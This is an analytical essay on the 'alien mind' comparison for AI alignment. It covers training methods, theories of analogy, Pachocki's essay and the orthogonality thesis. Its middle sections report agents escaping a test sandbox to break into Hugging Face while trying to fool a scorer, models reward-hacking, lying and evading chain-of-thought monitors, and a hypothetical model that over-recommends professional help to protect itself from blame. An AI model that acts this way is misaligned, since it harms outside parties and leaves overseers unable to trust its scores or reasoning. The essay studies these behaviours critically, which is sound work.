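# Whether comparing AI to an alien mind helps or misleads about aligning it

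## How language models are trained and how an analogy can be tested

AI alignment, or "steering" in everyday language, is the effort to get an AI system to aim at what people intend and to act by acceptable standards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes it more loosely in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. A system can do one without the other. It might do exactly what its user asked but harm a third person, or behave decently but misunderstand the task.

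Researchers, company leaders and journalists often explain why alignment is hard by comparing AI to a mind unlike ours, such as an alien, a monster behind a mask, the product of a second evolution, or a civilisation on its way to Earth. These comparisons affect what people expect. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an alien will look for strange motives, or for something hidden behind its friendly manner, and will want safeguards against them. Whether those expectations are sound depends partly on how developers make the systems and partly on how much people can learn about a thing by comparing it to something else.

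### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, which is a kind of neural network. A neural network consists of a very large number of simple calculating units that loosely imitate brain cells. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the network works through examples, and when it gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that it does better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, in which people write the instructions. In a neural network, even the patterns that the system relies on, such as shapes or word associations, emerge during training and are not coded by people.

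In pre-training, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, most of it by human writers. The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, gives the example of a base model that is given a quiz question and may continue with "What is the capital of Italy?", because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. Prediction still teaches the model a great deal. If it has seen enough Romantic poetry, it can recognise new poems in the style and write more of them. But pre-training pushes the model towards truth or kindness only where these help to predict what somebody wrote.

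Post-training turns the predictor into a model that follows instructions. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample requests. The mathematics hardly changes from pre-training. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the objective as raising the probability that the model assigns to an expert's whole response, which is equivalent to raising the sum of log p(token | question, earlier tokens) over every token in that response. The training data does change, from a large, broad body of text to a chosen set of examples.

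Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they score well and less likely when they score badly, so the model no longer needs an example to copy. In the version that made early chatbots usable, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a separate "reward model" to those preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method has a weakness because the scorer is itself a model, and *What Broke & Why* warns that models can be "flattered, padded, and fooled."

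For mathematics and programming, developers can replace that judge with a program that checks whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls this the method of choice for drawing out reasoning, and notes that developers have since extended it to tasks where a grader marks the work against a rubric. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the automatic check removes a component that a model could game. That seems right, but code can still pass a test without doing the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often discover loopholes in evaluations. Evaluations aren't training rewards, so this is only indirect evidence that models can also game checkable rewards.

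Before a reasoning model answers or acts, it writes text for itself, which researchers call its chain of thought. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A program gave each attempt two yes-or-no scores, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format, but did not score the reasoning in between. The model still began to check its own work and reconsider earlier steps during training. The rewards may have strengthened an existing habit rather than created a new one, since pre-training text contains many examples of people checking their work. This training strengthens any chain of thought that ends in a correct answer, presumably including muddled reasoning that reaches it by luck.

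This later training matters more than it used to. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that complex reasoning rarely emerges from pre-training alone, because ordinary text seldom contains the feedback a learner would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used.

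Two facts about this process support different comparisons. The first is that nobody writes the system's behaviour by hand. A programmer can make a tax program round down by writing a line of code that does so, but no such line makes a language model polite or makes it refuse to help a poisoner. Developers change the examples and the rewards, then check how the model behaves. They still have some influence over the result. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the character it wants the model to have in *Claude’s Constitution*, and states there that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour. It also warns that the behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals."

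The other fact is that the model first learns from human writing. Anthropic therefore expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, and uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" in Claude's constitution. This is the developer's expectation rather than a measured result. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude also uses the constitution to construct many kinds of synthetic training data, so the training material is not purely human. But a model that writes such data has already learned from human writing, so the human influence remains, though indirectly.

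People who focus on the behaviour that nobody wrote into a model tend to compare it to an alien, often to counter anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human. A chatbot writes like a person, and the comparison reminds people that it isn't one. But the comparison can bring back some anthropomorphism, since the aliens in most stories want things, keep secrets and make plans, much as people do. Calling a description anthropomorphic also doesn't show that it's false. Anthropic thinks that Claude is not a human but may be "humanlike in many ways", and both can be true.

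### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Such a likeness invites people to infer things about one thing, which philosophers call the target, from what they know about another, the source. In an argument by analogy, the source and target share some features, the source has a further feature, and people conclude that the target has it too, or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. People typically argue this way in domains they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, as Kenny Easwaran observes in *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of the philosopher Paul Bartha's book of that name, and AI is surely one of those domains.

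Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives a good example of an analogical argument from 1785. The philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they might have inhabitants.

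Counting likenesses and subtracting differences is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. "Same colour as" among swans and "same length as" among line segments are formally alike. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and carries over from one pair to the next along a chain. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to think that line segments of the same length do. Extra likeness can even weaken an argument. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the case for life is stronger for the earlier Mars.

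In *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse asked instead how the features are connected. She distinguished "horizontal" relations, the likenesses between source and target, from "vertical" ones, the connections among features within each. Earth and Mars both having moons is a horizontal likeness, but Reid's argument also depends on a vertical relation, whether having a moon helps make a planet habitable. Hesse set three conditions for an analogy: source and target must share observable properties, the vertical relations must be causal, and no essential property or causal relation of the source may be known to be missing from the target. Physicists once had much success modelling heat as a flowing fluid, but they later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved. For Hesse, this ruled out the analogy because conservation was central to the theory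 of flow.

Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed a dozen properties common to lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, then predicted that metal points would attract lightning because they attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal link between these properties and the attraction, but the strong correlation was enough to justify an experiment. Bartha also objects that a difference is essential only relative to a particular conclusion. His own test has two parts. In the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the feature being inferred. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference known to block it.

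How much the arguer wants to conclude also matters. People use some analogies to argue that a claim is probable, and others only to argue that it deserves investigation. Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals only to argue that natural selection was worth testing against the facts. Reid's conclusion was also modest, and the philosopher Susan Stebbing found his argument "suggestive" for that reason. John Stuart Mill judged it more harshly because so little was known about conditions relevant to life on the other planets. A person could reasonably take either Stebbing's or Mill's view of an alien analogy for AI.

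### Aliens, AI and values

In a simple version of the analogy, aliens' values differ from ours because they evolved elsewhere, and AI's values likewise differ because it arose by another process. Hesse's layout puts the source (aliens) and the target (AI) side by side.

| | Aliens (source) | AI system (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | arose by a process other than human evolution | arose by a process other than human evolution |
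| Difference | no contact with human culture | learned first from human writing |
| Inference | values differ from ours | values may differ from ours |

Evolution elsewhere would probably lead to different values because evolved creatures tend to care about the sorts of things that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and those things would differ in other surroundings. No one has met an alien, so this reasoning rests on theory and the study of animals on Earth. Mill's complaint about ignorance therefore applies to aliens, the source of the analogy, as well as to AI, its target.

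The phrase "another process" explains little in that answer, because different processes can produce the same result. If aliens would have strange values because nothing human influenced their development, then the analogy fails for a system pre-trained on human text. If they would have strange values because evolution keeps whatever succeeds, whether or not people would approve of it, then reinforcement learning looks at least partly similar, since it strengthens whatever scores well. It differs in that developers choose what to score, and no one does this for aliens.

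Training a model on human text may not give it human values, because learning to predict what people value isn't obviously the same as coming to value it. A historian may know exactly what a medieval bishop would say about usury and still lend at interest. But the historian has a life and upbringing to get her values from, and it's unclear what a language model would have in their place. The rival argument is that models come to share our values by learning from people's writing, as children learn values from the people around them. This needs the same scrutiny, because children bring inherited needs and attachments to that learning, and it's fair to ask whether learning from people would lead to shared values without them.

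The claim that an AI's values would differ from human values is easy to support but gives a developer almost no useful information, because any two people's values also differ somewhere. Supporting the claim that an AI would care nothing for human welfare requires a much tighter connection between how a mind arises and what it wants.

### Five claims in one comparison

People who call AI alien may be making five claims at once, about its origin, inner workings, generalisation, hidden aims and power, and someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* presents the worry that AI systems will be "too alien to be safe" as a single chain, in which machine learning leaves a system with a "complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives" that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training but lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems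 or unfamiliar situations.

Nobody disputes that AI has a different origin from the human mind. That difference alone implies little about safety, since a pocket calculator also has a nonhuman origin and nobody considers it dangerous.

Two systems can give the same answer through different internal processes, so researchers can't determine from conversation alone whether a language model works differently from a human mind. They have to examine what happens inside the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models' inner workings as poorly understood, but that doesn't make them strange, since human brains are poorly understood too.

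Generalisation is how a system behaves in situations that differ from those it trained on, so the evidence has to come from putting systems into new situations and observing them. Anthropic currently believes that training even a narrow behaviour often affects the model broadly. In its hypothetical example, a model learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, and picks up from the rule a general concern with protecting itself from blame. This failure would be strikingly human, so a system could generalise badly without being alien in any interesting sense.

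A stronger claim is that a system has hidden aims, meaning that it pursues something its developers didn't intend and conceals this from them. Showing this requires evidence of the aim and separate evidence that the system acts differently when it expects people to notice. Odd behaviour in plain view isn't enough. A mind also doesn't have to be strange to have hidden aims, since human embezzlers have them.

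Finally, the claim of greater power concerns what a system can do, regardless of its aims. Aliens who had crossed interstellar space would presumably be more capable than us, and comparing AI to them can lead people to assume, without argument, that AI is too. Testing the claim requires evidence about capabilities rather than motives. Power does make every other difference matter more, because a weak system with peculiar aims is a nuisance that its owners can switch off, while a strong one might prevent them from doing so.

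## OpenAI's chief scientist on "An Alien Mind"

Jakub Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. In the essay, he says no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up AI at full speed for much longer. Apart from the title, he uses "alien" only once, near the end, where he warns that "an alien intellect exceeding our own" could leave humanity behind. He makes his argument about alignment without the comparison, so readers can check how much it adds.

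### From "grown" to generalisation

Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" because developers produce it mainly by repeating one simple optimisation step, a small adjustment of weights, with an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the resulting network, as neuroscientists can in a brain, but nobody can fully describe how the whole network works. He therefore regards OpenAI's large training runs as experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

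He then argues that machine intelligence comes from a "fundamentally different process" than human intelligence, so people can't assume that it follows human principles by default or generalises from them as a human would. An AI might never have learned the principle of respecting privacy, or it might have learned it but apply it strangely, for instance by guarding emails but not medical records. Developers therefore have to check how an AI generalises, whereas a parent who teaches a child not to read her sister's diary can be fairly sure that she'll understand that letters are private too.

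Pachocki claims only that developers need evidence before they rely on AI having human principles, not that AI lacks them. AI's different origin is weak support for this, since a language model still learns first from human writing. A better reason is that people have little experience with these systems. Most of us have a fair idea of how someone who won't steal from a shop will behave in a warehouse, because we have known a lot of people. But nobody has used a new model for long, and its predecessor may have behaved differently.

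This leads him to generalisation, which he calls the fundamental challenge of alignment. Smarter systems work with more abstract concepts and in settings less like those they trained in, including settings with many other AIs. They may not carry over the values they learned, and developers may struggle to predict how they will act. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a similar view in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, without comparing AI to aliens. He considers "generalization without room for mistakes" the most fundamental problem, because some mistakes would be too catastrophic to learn from.

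Abilities usually carry over to new situations. A model that has learned to program, for example, can write programs unlike any it trained on. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues that alignment with human values carries over less well, because training favours simple solutions. A general method for solving problems is simpler than thousands of separate tricks, so training tends to find it, and this helps the model go on "acting smart" in new situations. But a model that does what people value and a model that does whatever graders reward can behave identically in training, and it's far from obvious that the first is simpler. The argument describes a tendency and doesn't show how large the gap will be. Pachocki makes a more cautious claim, that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

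### Goal alignment and value alignment

Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone sets it, which includes working out what the person means and whose instructions take priority. Value alignment is the ability to hold general principles and act reasonably on them when objectives are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar or hostile. He wants a value-aligned AI to act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity", whether or not it believes people are supervising it.

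Suppose a user asks an AI agent, which can act on a computer as well as write, to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon. A goal-aligned agent looks for the cheapest flight and asks about the dates if they're unclear. During the search, the agent finds a badly secured page of other travellers' booking codes, and could use one to cancel a stranger's reservation and free a cheap seat. A value-aligned agent leaves the codes alone even though nobody has told it to.

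Pachocki admits the boundary between goal alignment and value alignment is blurry, since caring about someone's goal means trying to infer the intentions and values behind it. The user in Lisbon's case presumably doesn't want a stolen seat, so an agent that fully understood the request would also leave the codes alone. The difference is clearer when the person giving the orders is malicious, because a goal-aligned agent would competently help a fraudster while a value-aligned one would refuse. When Pachocki writes about the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment.

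He leaves open which values those should be. Key4biz, an Italian technology and business news site, asks who decides, since a private American company's model reflects the company's commercial interests and its choice of data and rewards. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks integrity and love for humanity are good virtues but poor descriptions of what people ultimately want, and doubts that they would generalise as hoped in a superintelligent system. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* calls the whole idea of alignment "wildly under-articulated".

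These are fair objections to any claim that a company has finished aligning its AI. They matter less for recognising failure, because people can agree that a system has behaved badly without agreeing on a complete theory of human values. Breaking into another company's computers during a test is a clear enough example of bad behaviour.

### Why rewarding good behaviour is brittle

Developers can train a model towards good values by writing those values down in a document, such as a "spec" or a "constitution". During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another AI, scores the model's actions against the document. Pachocki says this can be very effective in the average case and is a core part of how companies make AI assistants.

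He calls the method brittle because it depends heavily on which situations the training covers and on how the model generalises from them. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for staying out of other people's accounts in ten thousand office tasks. The agent may have learned to respect what belongs to others, or to stay out of accounts only when a grader would notice. Both would earn the same rewards, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one it learned. The difference appears only when the agent does another kind of work, perhaps with nobody checking.

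Pachocki's example comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than trying to steal the answers.

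OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places more emphasis on the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. If their assigned goal was to show whether they could do the task as intended, they failed at goal alignment as well as value alignment.

Pachocki points out that the agents kept one boundary by not using "social engineering", which means manipulating people into giving access or information. But they did other things outside their task that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. This fits his claim that values can carry over unevenly. The evidence would be stronger if he had shown that the agents passed up good opportunities to manipulate people, because avoiding manipulation is easy when it offers no advantage.

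More tellingly, METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their assigned tasks. Explaining the limits more clearly might therefore not have stopped them. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* likewise argues, in general terms, that the main obstacle isn't AIs misunderstanding what their supervisors want.

Mowshowitz thinks Pachocki is wrong to treat a spec and a constitution as the same kind of thing. In his view, OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how a model should behave, while Claude's constitution is meant to give Claude a good character, and only the second approach could produce a system that stays aligned in unfamiliar circumstances. Part of his argument is that the people we'd trust with much greater power are trustworthy because of their character. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, has said the distinction doesn't matter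 much for alignment. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Mythos, an Anthropic model, recently reasoned its way into serious failures, so the evidence so far doesn't settle the disagreement in his favour.

Pachocki also describes a method that draws on the good behaviour in pre-training text, although intensive training towards difficult goals can weaken that behaviour. Since neither method is reliable, developers need a way to check whether they have worked.

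### Reading the model's reasoning

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki doesn't expect one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks that being able to check whether a model is aligned is arguably more important at present than the techniques for aligning it. OpenAI's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning as it works.

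The method relies on reasoning models getting much of their ability from writing out their reasoning. A model will probably have to write out a complicated harmful plan too. If developers penalised every suspicious sentence, the model might stop planning harm, or it might keep planning in more innocent language, and either change would avoid the penalty. OpenAI therefore tries to reward results and leave the reasoning alone, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to disguise it. Pachocki says the company hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it.

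OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that reading a model's chain of thought can't reveal bad tendencies that don't depend on written reasoning. Investigators can still learn things from it that they couldn't learn from behaviour alone. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, along with the messages they sent each other. Someone who saw only the break-in would have had trouble telling whether the agents wanted the answers or information about the scorer.

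Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, and when they reward or penalise a message, they may also change the reasoning around it. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pre-training makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

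OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. In a large simulation of internal work, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Most of the evidence that it is harder to monitor comes from adversarial tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do when told to more than what it does in ordinary use.

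Those findings are hard to reconcile. If the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its chain of thought, a fall in flags could mean better behaviour, less visible evidence, or both. Mowshowitz accepts that Astra may be better aligned in some ways but doubts the general claim, and would like OpenAI to say precisely what has improved. The figure from the simulation is a partial answer, though OpenAI produced it by testing its own model.

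Mowshowitz also noticed that Pachocki doesn't mention changes to the network's design in his three reasons, even to dismiss them. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of "looped Transformers". A transformer is the standard network for language models, and a looped one passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work before writing anything. The experts' main fear was that other companies would copy the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

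A human who couldn't read an alien's thoughts could do nothing about it, but AI companies can decide whether to build systems whose reasoning people can read. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", so OpenAI already knew about the risk of losing it. He remains hopeful that researchers can improve the method and combine it with monitors that examine activity inside the network.

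TechRadar's *We can’t control AI if we can’t control where it gets its*, a reply by the founder of the company Geo, argues that a person approving an AI's decision needs a different safeguard, a record of where the AI got its information and how trustworthy each source was. Such a record could expose a decision based on a false claim, but it would help much less against an agent that knows it is breaking the rules.

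### Which steps need an alien

We can see what the word "alien" adds by replacing the AI in Pachocki's argument with something more familiar. It could be a powerful human stranger, such as a contractor whose past nobody knows and who has access to every computer in a hospital, or a complicated machine that nobody fully understands.

| Step in the argument | Human stranger | Poorly understood machine |
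|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully describe how it works | Holds | Holds |
| It arose by a different process from human intelligence | Fails | Holds |
| People can't assume that it has good principles | Holds | Holds |
| People can't assume that it extends principles as humans do | Mostly fails | Holds, if it learns principles at all |
| It may behave differently when it believes nobody is watching | Holds | Usually fails |

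Most of the argument also applies to the stranger. The hospital would be foolish to assume he was honest, and would have good reason to worry about what he did at night. Reading his private notes would be roughly equivalent to chain-of-thought monitoring, and would be useful until he learned to write them with a reader in mind.

Comparing AI to a machine fits the uncertainty about how AI works, which engineers already know how to handle by testing in many conditions and keeping a margin of safety. But an ordinary machine doesn't form a belief about whether someone is supervising it, so Pachocki's demand that AI hold its values without supervision makes more sense for something like an employee.

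Only Pachocki's claim about generalising differently from people depends on the system being unlike a human mind, and "nonhuman" would be enough to describe that. "Alien" also suggests a mind free of human influence, and perhaps one with a settled purpose of its own, but his argument doesn't depend on either.

The Hugging Face attack gives this claim only limited support. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account, METR investigator Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports that agents pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group, "in a very human way". OpenAI believes the agents' unauthorised communication began as generalisation from training in which it let agents work together. In Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, a psychologist writes that AI, like humans, is a product of what it has learned, and quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria's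 observation that OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful. People normally want those qualities in an employee.

But the agents had learned from human writing, so they might have produced familiar appeals to loyalty and sacrifice whatever was going on inside the network. Their uneven principles don't show that their minds are alien either. The agents avoided manipulating people while breaking into their computers, but humans can be similarly inconsistent, and some burglars would never cheat a friend. The incident is good evidence that values can fail to carry over to new situations, but much weaker evidence that they fail in a way peculiar to nonhuman minds.

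The choice of comparison affects where investigators look. Someone picturing an alien may search for a strange desire behind the break-in, while someone picturing an employee under pressure will ask what the employer rewarded and whether admitting defeat was a real option. The employee comparison leads more directly to OpenAI's findings that agents rarely gave up, even when tasks appeared impossible, and that cheating had earned rewards during an earlier training run.

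### How people received the essay

Mowshowitz agreed with most of the essay and called it probably the best account of the overall situation to come from inside a major AI laboratory. He shared Pachocki's view that alignment is the central problem and that developers need to speed up work on it while slowing the growth of AI's abilities. But he considered relying on AI to do the alignment research the worst possible plan, especially if the AI's own alignment is fragile. He also wanted OpenAI to turn its words into firm commitments. In *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws*, Michael Parekh (2026) judged the essay the most candid statement from a leading laboratory that year and compared goal and value alignment with Asimov's laws for robots.

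None of this agreement depends on AI being alien. Some of the press coverage gave the idea more prominence than Pachocki had. In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) wrote that Pachocki thought AI was best understood as something like an alien lifeform, which Pachocki never says. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* said he warned of "unchecked alien intelligence", but the essay's phrase is "unchecked progress". *RSI真的来了！*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, changed a quotation. Pachocki had written that training runs are experiments and that OpenAI is "sometimes surprised" by the results. In the Chinese version, the experiments are unfathomable and the results often leave the company awestruck.

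Kahn also found part of the essay's argument circular, since Pachocki's best reason for quickly training smarter models is the need for defences against other AI. Key4biz makes a similar criticism but focuses more on the language. It says Pachocki presents progress "almost like a law of nature", in which more computing power makes models stronger and stronger models help to build their successors. In its view, this makes one company's industrial strategy look inevitable and draws attention away from who decided to accelerate and who pays for it. The focus on an "alien mind" also obscures the data centres, chips and investors involved. Key4biz adds that fear can be good for business, because the more dangerous and incomprehensible AI seems, the more valuable the few companies able to manage it become.

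Scholars have made the same complaint about other technologies. Mother Jones' *How Nature Metaphors Shade Technology Companies From Scrutiny* (2023) gives the example of "the cloud", which makes data storage sound harmless and distant despite the harm it does to the environment. The historian Paul N. Edwards describes how technology can come to seem as ordinary as trees and daylight. If this is the worry, "grown" is more suspect than "alien", because people don't usually ask who is responsible for how a plant turns out.

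The complaint is partly right. Pachocki does call AI's increasing role in its own development "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress". But he also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research and has chosen to prioritize other work, and that people need to make "a conscious choice" about how to proceed. Mowshowitz cites the mathematics example as evidence that companies can steer which abilities AI develops. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident also supports this view, because the company chose the rewards and the tests, and ran the tests with reduced safeguards.

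Key4biz concludes that AI is a tool without autonomy or intentions, not an alien. That view doesn't help explain why hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives, and Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI has now stopped describing AI as merely a tool.

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the method that trains models on human preferences, later gave a more specific account of the danger than the alien comparison. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack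 followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. Researchers can test his explanation more easily than a general claim that AI is strange, because he specifies what the models are after and predicts trouble wherever cheating raises scores.

Talking Points Memo asks whether dangerous behaviour is inherent in advanced AI or whether the teams building it are reckless, and concludes that the policy response would be much the same. That may be true of regulation, since either answer justifies strict safety rules, but the answer matters a great deal for alignment research. Better tests and tighter security might fix recklessness. If Christiano is right about what training rewards, though, a careful company using the same methods would still have the problem.

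## The space of possible minds

Pachocki's word "alien" loosely expresses an older idea, that human minds occupy a small region of all possible minds, so an artificial mind may be very different from ours. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the structure of this "space of possible minds" in 1984. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, uses Sloman's phrase to cover the minds that exist on Earth, those that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds, and every AI that people might build. Aliens and chatbots both belong to this space, but how close they are to each other or to us is an open question.

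Sloman cared more about the shape of the space than its size. According to *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), he thought it had many discontinuities and no single boundary between things with minds and things without. This makes it hard to measure how far a system is from us. A system could use words much as people do but remember very differently, and there's no obvious way to combine those differences into a single distance.

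### Why people underestimate the distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI is dangerous, used the map to warn against anthropomorphism. The warning appears in his draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008).

He uses genetics to explain why human minds are similar. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. If people inherit the genes independently, only 1 person in 1,024 has the full set, so natural selection favors it only weakly. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if almost everyone has the parts. Robins, for example, vary in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings.

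Since everyone we meet has much the same mental machinery, we can predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place. We keep doing this even when it doesn't work. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people firmly said that God could be in several places at once, but then retold stories as if he were in one place and did one thing at a time. People made the same mistake, to a lesser extent, about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered the whole Earth.

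Picturing an alien doesn't necessarily help, because people may still give it human desires. Yudkowsky mentions the bug-eyed monsters on old magazine covers that carried off women in torn dresses, although nothing in a giant insect's evolution would make it find a woman attractive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrows this example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and adds that an AI could be much less like us than a real alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or offspring, and a social one might resent freeloaders, but an AI needn't have any of these concerns.

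That claim was reasonable about artificial minds in general, but today's language models are an unusual sample because they learn first from human writing.

Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* illustrates how large the space is by considering only the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. Any claim that all of these minds do something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while any claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid generalising about all possible minds and should ask how a particular mind works. This advice applies to pessimists too, because "AIs will be hostile" is also a generalisation.

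He also suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. People and petunias share molecular parts such as ATP synthase, an enzyme that has hardly changed in two billion years. Phil Goetz, commenting on the post, agreed that the space was very large but thought the enzyme was a bad argument for it. He pointed out that every English document uses the word "the", but this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu in English than like a play in another language. By the same reasoning, a computer that shares no enzymes with us could still resemble us in how it reasons or what it values.

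### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a brilliant planner might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, where almost any point is a possible agent.

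There are some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to represent complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom gives a few reasons why a highly intelligent agent might keep counting sand, though many people's first reaction is that it would realise this is pointless. David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, no discovery about what matters would change the sand-counter's behaviour unless it already wanted something else. Even if Hume was wrong and there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, the thesis could still hold, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever it takes to understand those facts.

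Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This indifference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to happen on Tuesdays. Someone who counts wisdom as part of intelligence will reject Bostrom's thesis as worded, but might agree with him about what such a planner could do.

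The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Nor does it imply that training is equally likely to produce every goal. A child from a loving home could in principle grow up to care only about counting sand, but this is so unlikely that parents don't worry about it. The thesis is useful because it counters the comforting argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI would automatically be good.

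Bostrom separately claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. This is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal in code, but less so for language models. They pick up many humanlike dispositions in pre-training, and giving them a lasting goal of counting sand would probably take deliberate work.

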